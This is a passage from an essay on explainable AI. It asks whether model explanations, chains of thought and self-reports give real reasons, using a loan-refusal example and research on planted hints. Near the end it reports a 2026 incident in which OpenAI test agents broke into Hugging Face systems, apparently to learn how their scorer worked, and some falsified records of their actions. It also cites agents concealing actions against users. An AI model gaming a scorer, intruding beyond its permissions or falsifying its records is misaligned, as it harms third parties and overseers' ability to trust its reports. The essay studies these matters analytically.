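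Some of these faults may be fixable. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a model's activation to reconstruct the text it has read, then have a separate model answer questions about that text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a simple program can read chosen facts from its activations. Either approach could help a bank confirm that a model had registered the applicant's debt, but the bank would still need an intervention to establish that the debt affected the decision.

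### Whether a traced cause is a reason

Suppose engineers overcome all these problems. They trace the refusal from the £21,000 figure, through a feature representing heavy debt, to the output, and every intervention has the predicted effect. They would have found an explanatory reason for the refusal, including much of what the complete log left out. They could also tell whether a debt that was sufficient for refusal actually contributed to it.

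Researchers who trace the causes of a model's refusal might still not have found a motivating reason for it. The trace could explain the refusal only in the way that a rise in pressure explains an explosion.

The language-switching case is less clear. If a person answered an English letter in Russian because they thought the writer was Russian, that belief would be their motivating reason, even if it was mistaken. Opus 4.6 had an internal state associated with Russian before it replied in Russian. If an intervention confirmed that this state led to the reply, the state would have played much the same part as the person's belief. But whether the model took anything to favour answering in Russian depends on what acting for a reason requires. The faulty training data would explain how the state arose, but nothing in that chain of causes would make Russian the right language for the reply.

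## The reasons a model states for itself

If the bank uses a language model to decide on loans, it can get a reason in words without tracing causes through the network. The model may write out its reasoning before it gives a decision, and an employee can prompt it afterwards to explain the decision. Unlike a log entry or an attribution score, a sentence such as "I refused because the debt is high for this income" has the form people use to give their motivating reasons. But the model can produce that sentence whether or not the debt affected the refusal.

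A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. A *self-explanation* is what it writes when someone asks afterward why it gave that answer. A language model calculates each token from all the text so far, so the chain of thought is part of the input to the answer and can help cause it. The model produces a self-explanation after the answer, in a new calculation that is not guaranteed to use whatever led to the answer. It might construct a plausible reason from the file and the refusal, as a new employee might when explaining a colleague's decision.

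### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, looked at 1,000 papers on chains of thought and found that 217 relied on them as accounts of what a model computes. They give four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to be faithful:

- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
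- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the written reasoning and not on something else that the reasoning hides.
- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical cause of the answer, though it needn't describe every calculation in the network.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Suppose the bank's prompt includes a branch manager's note recommending refusal, and the model would have approved the loan without the note. A chain of thought that discusses only the debt would be incomplete.

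Barez and colleagues list soundness as a necessary condition, but it fits poorly with the others. They accept that a model can reason badly, and an accurate description of bad reasoning would be unsound. It seems better to treat soundness as a test of whether the reasoning was good.

A careful reader can catch some cases where a model's written reasoning is incomplete. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, use the correct value of 13 in the next step, and reach the right perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so part of the calculation must be missing from the text.

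### Planted hints

Omissions are harder to spot, so researchers introduce a possible influence on the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. A complete chain of thought would mention the hint in those cases.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B, and the models often chose that position for the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

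In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In a test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Reasoning training therefore seems to help, although DeepSeek-R1's rate differed a good deal between the two tests. These models are now old, and current ones may do better or worse.

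Many reasoning models write a separate answer text after the chain of thought, and users may see only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5 per cent of its chains of thought but only 72.5 per cent of its answer texts. These figures come from a keyword search, which also counts passing mentions, so they aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 39 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer text did not in 62.7 per cent of cases with unethical hints, compared with 38.7 per cent for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people. A length limit may have cut some answers short and inflated these figures. Still, a bank that logged only the refusal letter could lose its best evidence that the manager's note had mattered.

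A hint can also shape the reasoning steps themselves. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included a cosine of 0.8 and ended in 4. An attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

In the same research, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 but gave a mistaken explanation of how it had done so. The attribution graph showed features that worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, together with features that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of chain of thought, but the description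 came after the answer, so it could not have contributed to it. The model probably learned to describe addition from human-written text, while training gave it a different way of adding.

Researchers can rarely trace an answer this fully. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore planted a known cause and looked for signs that the model's later explanation used it. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Qwen3-1.7B chose the expert's answer 68.3 percentage points more often with the sentence than without it, Llama-3.2-3B 63.8 points and Qwen3-8B 65.0 points.

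The next prompt gave X as the model's answer and continued, "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 per cent of cases respectively. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.1 per cent of explanations when it had followed the expert's opinion and in 16.7 per cent when it had not. Each explanation stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

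If an explanation doesn't mention the expert, its text can't show whether the expert's opinion influenced it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models with three methods, and paired each with a control that removed the information about which answer the expert had named.

One method replaces a model's components to see which ones carry the effect of a hint. In one test, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91 per cent of the hint's effect on the model's answer. In a later test with a different hint, the best components recovered 1.85 times as much of the hint's effect on the model's explanation as random components of the same kind from the same layers, less than the factor of 2 Eftekharizadeh required. A component can score well simply because the model needs it to write fluent text.

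Another method copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's measure, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different answer moved them by 0.189. Copying activations from almost any other run would apparently have had a similar effect.

For the main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for patterns in the activations that would reveal which answer the expert had named. They accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation. However, the expert's sentence is still in the prompt when the model explains its answer, so the model processes those words again and its early layers are bound to represent them. The opinion was indeed easiest to read at layer 3 in one model and layer 2 in another.

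To test whether the explanation *used* the opinion, Eftekharizadeh erased the pattern or replaced it with the one for another answer, then compared the resulting shift in the probabilities for the explanation's first token with the shift from changing the expert's opinion in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was about 0.01 per cent of that from changing the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.28 per cent, which clearly exceeded the effect of a random pattern with similar statistics.

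Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels that recorded which answer the expert had named, then fitted a new pattern by the same procedure. The new pattern carried no information about the opinion but still produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the fitting procedure.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern. But the edits along the real pattern were about three times as large as those along the scrambled one, which could explain the difference. The design is ambiguous too, because changing the expert's opinion also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain.

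Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access to the opinion is "not established" in the three main models, which is weaker than saying that it doesn't exist. The edits affected only one position in the text, so they could have missed information that a model spreads over many positions. The models were also small, and sometimes had to explain answers they hadn't chosen. Finding the manager's note in the activations while the model writes a refusal letter wouldn't show that the note influenced the letter, just as finding a postcode in a credit model wouldn't show that the model used it.

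### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness. A network does many calculations at once, and a readable text has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still correctly describe other factors that led to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention it. They then replaced these chains of thought with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time, and in one setting 60 per cent, so the text had affected the answer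 even though it didn't mention the hint. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of them, but the results held when the researchers used only texts containing none of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance over 16 attempts was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints. They take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that single responses had merely been incomplete.

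This measure is generous. If a model mentions the hint in only 10 of 100 responses, a random selection of 16 will include at least one mention 84 per cent of the time, but the applicant gets only one letter. Zaman and Srivastava answer a similar objection by arguing that random mentions would have produced similar rises for all three hints. Their argument isn't decisive, because the rise would be small either way for a hint that a model almost never mentions.

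Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading that question and that chain of thought. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)

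When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three question sets. The hint changed the reasoning, and the changed reasoning affected the answer even when the question no longer contained the hint.

In the loan case, the manager's note might make the model focus on the debt in its reasoning, and that reasoning might then lead to a refusal. A letter giving the debt as the reason would be accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that the bank would have lent the money without the note. Zaman and Srivastava would call the letter incomplete, while Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it omits a critical cause. Either way, the applicant has been misled. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the text worthless.

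### When the written reasoning matters

A model's answer depends more on its chain of thought when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on difficult reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent respectively.

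The planted errors were wrong numbers or operations in the mathematics problems and false statements in the other sets, so the type of error might have explained the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also tested false statements in school mathematics and wrong numbers in harder arithmetic. The false statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the wrong numbers in 64.5 per cent, so difficulty mattered more than the type of error. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning training followed fewer of the errors and was less affected by difficulty.

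A model can easily compare an estimate of 34 per cent with a limit of 20, so its written reasoning about this applicant might have little effect on the refusal. The reasoning would probably matter more in a borderline case with conflicting evidence. Even then, it could omit other causes of the decision, and Jia and Mu don't claim that it describes the model's internal calculations.

Some steps also matter much more than others. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue 50 times from each point in a chain of thought and counted how often they reached their original final answer:

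importance of a step = *P*(original answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(original answer, continuing from before it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first step made no difference, although the two look equally important. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

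Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model specially trained as a judge did fairly well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when it was right. A loan officer reading a chain of thought would also have only the text.

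Important steps were more common on harder sets of problems, which agrees with Jia and Mu's result. But the measure can miss steps the model relies on. If nearly every continuation would have brought up the applicant's debt anyway, the step that mentions it scores close to zero, even if the refusal depends on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses similar resampling to study hints, which could affect the reasoning at one point or bias all of it slightly.

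### Training models to report on themselves

Models can learn to describe their own decisions more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person's choices depended on five factors, such as ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and +100. The training examples never included the weights. The researchers then used 50 new choices per person to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model in separate conversations what weights it was using.

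The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Versions without the training on choices scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so the models couldn't have got these results from common sense. After the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For decisions without trained weights, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

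This is encouraging for a bank that wants to ask its model for reasons, but the weights describe a pattern across many choices and may not explain the one the applicant is asking about. The model could correctly report that it usually gives debt a large weight and still give the wrong reason for a refusal in which the manager's note was decisive.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain single decisions by predicting how an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training explanations described the models' behaviour before this training, which changed that behaviour slightly despite a penalty on such changes. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the models' own explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63 per cent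 for refusals of requests. The models had therefore learned to do more than reproduce the training explanations. Without the penalty, their explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts at many positions. Copies that strongly affected the answer usually strongly affected the explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation had come to reuse parts of the calculation behind the answer. Eftekharizadeh's controls are a reason for caution, because some positions may affect any output, which alone would produce some correlation. The lower correlation without the penalty makes this less likely to explain the whole result.

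Researchers disagree about whether such reports count as introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open, since training a model to choose in a certain way might also teach it to describe itself that way without inspecting its internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that can't be reproduced from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal value passes a threshold meets the first condition but not the second.

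In earlier work, Claude models had sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four other models and added cases where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models frequently reported alterations in these cases too, so they may have been detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues consider Plunkett and colleagues' controls strong, but agree that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring during the decision.

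The applicant doesn't need this strong form of introspection. Stored self-knowledge would be enough if the reported reason was accurate and changed whenever the real cause changed. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training may not achieve even that. The researchers trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on normal text, but when the researchers overwrote the activation, many reports did not follow the change. The models had learned to predict the activation from other information, as someone might guess the temperature from the date without looking at a thermometer.

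Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including overwritten activations in the training, with the new number as the correct report. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. Something as complex as the weight a model gives to debt would also be much harder to overwrite. A bank would have to test most stated reasons by changing the file instead, for example by removing the manager's note and rerunning the model. If the model then approves the loan, a letter that mentioned only the debt left out something that changed the decision.

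## Whether an AI system acts for reasons at all

An experiment such as removing the manager's note can identify an explanatory reason for the refusal, but a motivating reason has to be something the model took to favour refusing. If AI systems never take anything to favour an action, the refusal had no motivating reason, and no logs or experiments could find one.

### Being caused to act and acting for a reason

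When a room falls below 22 degrees, the drop in temperature closes a switch in the thermostat and the heating comes on. The cold is the reason the heating comes on, but the thermostat doesn't consider the cold a reason to do anything.

A chess program is harder to describe this way. It calculates where its moves could lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. If it moves its queen out of danger, people naturally say it wanted to save the queen, and this helps them predict what it will do next time.

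A person who turns up the heating because her guests are cold treats their discomfort as a reason to do so. She can weigh it against the cost of the gas. If she learns that the guests are about to leave, she will see that she has much less reason to turn it up. If someone asks why their comfort matters, she can answer. A chess program can also trade one advantage against another, but it contains nothing about why anyone should want to win.

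A belief can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Suppose a loan officer opens an applicant's file and the size of the debt startles her so much that her hand slips and clicks "refuse". Her belief about the debt caused the refusal, but she didn't refuse for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. They agree that a belief must cause an action in the right way to be the agent's reason for it, but they disagree about what the right way is. Tracing an AI system's refusal to an internal state that represents debt therefore isn't enough to show that the system refused for that reason.

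### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and desires without first settling what they are. As Zerilli explains, he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, and so can predict what a chainsaw will do from a diagram of its moving parts. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, an observer can predict a chess computer's move by ranking the 20 or 30 possible moves from wisest to most foolish and expecting one of the best four, which is much easier than following millions of lines of code.

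Zerilli uses Dennett's idea to defend simple explanations of complicated models. In Zerilli's view, an explanation is often enough for people to judge whether a decision was justified if it has roughly the form of beliefs and desires, which keeps it short, and lets them predict the system's other decisions much better than chance. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask what the councillors hoped to achieve, not what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over a person's job, people should by default hold it to the same standard.

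Zerilli's main example is a neural network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending when they come up for parole. Its "beliefs" include the facts in the prisoner's file and the generalisations it learned in training. One such generalisation might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk, and that all others are low-risk. Anyone who knows this can predict a low risk score for an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7. If the network had instead learned to associate Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge the score on that basis without knowing the network's weights.

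The parole network's "desires" are less interesting, because it only reproduces the kind of answers in its training data. Zerilli admits that its goal amounts to doing what it does. A thermostat maintains a set temperature even if someone opens a window, and in this respect it is more like an agent than a credit model is. Zerilli replies that knowing a system's purpose still helps people predict its behaviour, however trivial the purpose is.

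This is a good argument about what people need to judge a decision, but it gives little support to the motivating claim. Zerilli holds only that something plays the role of a belief when people interpret machines, not that machines literally have beliefs. An explanation can also predict well while citing a factor the model didn't use. Zerilli discusses a model that uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cited race would be false as an account of what the model acted on, but Zerilli still considers it valuable, if somewhat misleading, because it might predict the scores accurately and draw attention to discrimination.

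Zerilli also accepts that people sometimes need to know more than a system's apparent beliefs. A medical model might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely explanation is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, so it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects patients. To judge a recommendation based on this association, a doctor has to know how hospitals treat these patients, as well as what the model "believes".

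Zerilli assumed that the AI systems under discussion were too simple for ulterior motives or deception, unlike a parole officer, who might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release. That is still reasonable for a parole network, but it no longer holds for all AI systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases trying to conceal what they had done. A belief-and-desire explanation that predicts such an agent's behaviour in routine cases could fail when the agent has something to hide.

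### Why a human decision-maker might want the system's reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) are more willing to speak of a system's motivating reasons. Their argument is about the person who has to decide whether to follow its advice.

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling an important post with the help of software that ranks the applicants. The software recommends three people, and April, a Black woman, is in its top ten but not its top three. Herbert has read the ten applications himself and thinks she belongs in the top three. He has good but not conclusive reasons: her relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, knowledge of a foreign language and experience of working abroad.

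Herbert knows that a trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, but also that such systems can have hidden biases. The software may have marked April down because she is a Black woman, or because it detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule the software will be arbitrary. If he follows it and it is biased, he will discriminate against April without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues argue that he would then not be morally responsible for the discrimination, although the company may have kept a person in the process so that someone would be responsible.

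The software can change Herbert's decision only when they disagree, so that is when its advice is most useful. The problem therefore remains even though they will usually agree.

To resolve a disagreement, Herbert has to know what it is about. In a *disagreement of fact*, he and the software have different information. For example, he may wrongly believe that April has more experience than the other applicants. In a *disagreement of relation*, they have the same information but treat it differently. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour and counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

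Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the bribe had cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April in its own right, or both. Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs an explanation that gives the system's reasons, how strong they are and how they affect each other.

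They can speak of the system's reasons because they define a motivating reason by its function, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output. The system need not be aware of it. They call a system a reasoner if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions from certain premises. This definition seems too broad. A thermostat is disposed to "conclude" that the heating should be on when the temperature is below 22 degrees, so it too would seem to act for reasons.

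Herbert's problem is real, but he may be able to solve it without attributing motivating reasons to the software. An engineer could delete the degree from April's file, leave the bribe in, and see whether her ranking is still lower than it would be with both removed. If it is, the bribe lowers her ranking on its own. Herbert could then decide for himself whether a bribe by an applicant's mother is a good reason to reject the applicant, even if it was merely a cause of the software's ranking and not a reason the software acted on.

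Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but they concede that some systems may have no decision process in the relevant sense. They suggest explaining those systems from outside, by interpreting their behaviour. Herbert might find such an explanation useful, but it couldn't show him the system's reasons for acting, because there might not be any.

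### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies directly to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. A reason explanation, in this debate, explains a decision by the decision-maker's motivating reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. The two main families of accounts of reason explanations are causal and interpretative. Causal accounts include those based on dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways.
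2. On a causal account, the decision-maker's internal states must provide a basis for its taking something to favour the decision. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do this.
3. On an interpretative account, the explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker treats something as a reason. The decision-maker must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs.
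4. Black-box models, and the methods designed to explain them, don't meet these interpretative conditions.

Graff concludes that explainable AI doesn't provide reason explanations and that its results are better thought of in other ways, such as causal explanations. Graff also warns that talk of a model's reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the model too much. Herbert might assume, for instance, that software with "reasons" for rejecting April had also thought about whether those reasons were fair.

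The division into causal and interpretative accounts omits some others, such as the view that giving a reason means taking on a commitment. But it covers the positions Graff attacks. Zerilli's use of the intentional stance is a kind of interpretation, and Baum and colleagues rely on dispositions.

The premise about causal accounts is convincing for the bank's credit model. The model produces an estimate, and the bank refuses applicants whose estimate is above its limit. A charity could use the same model, unchanged, to find people likely to get into difficulty and offer them grants. The applicant's £21,000 debt would raise the estimate in the same way, but it would now lead to an offer of money, so nothing inside the model makes the debt count for or against giving the applicant money.

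The premise is weaker as a general claim about neural networks. It is also unclear how the states of brain cells could be the basis for taking something to be a reason, yet people do take things to be reasons. There is plenty of other evidence that they do, including their own experience. Anyone who argues that AI systems act for reasons would need other evidence too, but the lack of a theory doesn't show that no such evidence exists.

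A decision-maker can meet Graff's interpretative conditions without explaining itself. A cat, for example, can't say why it is scratching at the door, but its owner can explain that it wants its dinner, and anyone can understand why dinner matters to a cat.

The image classifiers that Zerilli discusses still don't qualify as acting for reasons. One told wolves from huskies by whether the photograph contained snow, because the training photographs of wolves generally did. Zerilli describes this model as believing that snow indicates a wolf. The only explanation for why it takes snow to indicate a wolf is that the training photographs gave it certain weights. A person could cite those photographs as evidence, but the model no longer has them and can't treat them as evidence. It also has no recognisable concern that identifying the animal correctly would serve.

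If Graff is right about such models, people who ask for reasons may be asking for something that doesn't exist. Taylor (2023) describes a similar difficulty in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. Moral arguments for giving people explanations often require information about reasons, which may be difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. Taylor thinks this threatens the claim that people have a right to an explanation.

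### Whether language-model agents escape the objection

Graff's argument is about black-box models and the methods for explaining their classifications. A language-model agent can state an aim, make a plan and revise the plan when it fails. If an employee asks the bank's agent why debt matters, it can write that people with large debts are more likely to miss payments. If asked why that matters, it can add that missed payments cost the bank money and can leave the borrower worse off. The agent appears to have the recognisable concerns and beliefs that interpretative accounts require.

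But the answers also have to be accurate, and models' explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. The agent could have learned to write these sentences from books about banking, regardless of what caused this refusal. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether a language model that explains itself is giving reasons or only producing text that looks like reasons.

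Sceptics sometimes argue that language models can't reason because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the "redescription fallacy" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. These sceptics treat the task that developers used to train a model as a complete description of what the model does, and they ignore the later stages of training, which have other goals. The same argument would rule out language models acting for reasons without anyone examining a model, so it can't settle whether they do.

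They also point out that good performance on a task is only provisional evidence of the underlying ability, because a model can succeed by relying on superficial patterns and may then fail when the wording changes slightly. A few sensible answers about debt are therefore weak evidence that an agent treats debt as a reason.

The bank could get better evidence by testing whether the agent's decisions change as they would for someone who treated the debt as a reason to refuse. It could add to the file that the applicant's sister will pay off the whole debt next week. A loan officer who saw the debt as a risk to repayment would then mostly stop counting it against the applicant. It could also tell the agent that the bank is now giving hardship grants, which should make debt count in the applicant's favour. Finally, it could reword the file without changing any facts, which should not affect the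 decision. If the agent passed all these tests, including in unfamiliar cases, it would be hard to explain its behaviour without mentioning something like a concern about repayment. The credit model would fail the first test because it has no input for the sister's promise.

This would be good evidence on an interpretative account. On a causal account, researchers would also have to look inside the model. According to Hornischer and Leitgeb, the philosopher David Chalmers argued at a conference in 2025 that interpretability researchers should describe networks in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be. Some methods for this exist. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a language model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects,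 which showed that it had been using that information. But a model can use information about debt without taking the debt to favour a refusal. Researchers would need to find a state that links the debt to refusing when repayment is the concern, and not otherwise.

Even an agent that acts for reasons may not have acted for the reason given in the letter. Suppose the bank's agent runs the credit model and has instructions to refuse anyone whose estimate is over a limit. If it refused for a reason, the reason was probably that the estimate was over the limit, or that the bank had told it to refuse in such cases. The debt explains the estimate, but the agent might never have considered the debt. A human clerk in the same position would have the same sort of reason.

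### What motivated a group of OpenAI's agents

Investigators have already tried to establish the motives of real AI agents. In July 2026, a group of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's early explanation, according to The Decoder, was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work.

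Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

The inference depended partly on what the agents believed. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and some of the tasks were, because of faults in the test. An agent that believed this would have little use for a stolen solution, but it could still hope to pass by learning how the marking worked. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. If the agents acted for reasons, they were like Parfit jumping into the canal to escape a fire that didn't exist. An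 investigator who looked only at how the scorer really worked would struggle to understand what they did.

Some of the transcripts look like deliberation. One agent considered an experiment that might have spoiled its own task. It wrote that the experiment would help in at most the remaining 5 per cent of cases, against a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent, and abandoned the idea. METR's *Brief independent investigation* quotes the reasoning of another agent, which recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. The motive METR described was therefore the main one in a large group, and individual agents could differ.

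METR was careful about how much it claimed. It wrote that the agents "seemed" to have this motive, and it gave several reasons for doubt:

- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These often made mistakes.
- The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.
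- The other 95 per cent or so ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn, so METR couldn't question it or run new tests on it.
- In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. All the cases METR found were small trials, and the agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing without questioning it, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. This is a particular danger for interpretative explanations, because an interpreter who is trying to show why a decision seemed good to the agent may find a sensible motive where there was none.

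The conclusion about the scorer still seems more likely than the theory about stolen solutions, because it fits the agents' actions and messages as well as their chains of thought. On an interpretative account, this fit is fairly good evidence of a motivating reason. The agents had a recognisable aim, to pass, and beliefs that made sense of what they did.

METR's explanation of why so many agents joined in is more mixed. It found that they expected the group's research to be useful, which could be a consideration they acted on. It also found that they were generally inclined to help their peers. That inclination may be more like the generosity of Alvarez's Fred, which explains why he gives to charity but isn't his reason for giving. One researcher observed that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents, which might account for the inclination, but the investigation didn't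 cover the origins of the behaviour.

On a causal account, the evidence is much weaker, because nobody tested the effect of changing the agents' beliefs. Researchers with access to the internal model could repeat the test and tell some of the agents truthfully that the scorer would not check how they reached their answers. According to The Decoder, METR had asked in July for investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. If the agents who were told this ignored the scorer and the others didn't, the false belief would almost certainly have been a cause of the attack. That result would probably convince Baum and colleagues that the agents had motivating reasons. Someone who accepts Graff's premise about causal accounts could still ask why the belief counts as something the agents took to favour the attack, and not just as a cause of the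 attack.

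## Giving a reason as a commitment

People often don't know what led them to a decision and invent a plausible reason afterwards, which others usually accept. Critics of AI explanations often assume that people can give their real reasons. If people can't, it seems a double standard to accept a loan officer's explanation but reject a bank model's post-hoc explanation for failing to describe the real calculation. Zerilli and three colleagues made this argument in 2019, and the philosopher Buckner has made a similar one. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls it the equal opacity argument and disputes it.

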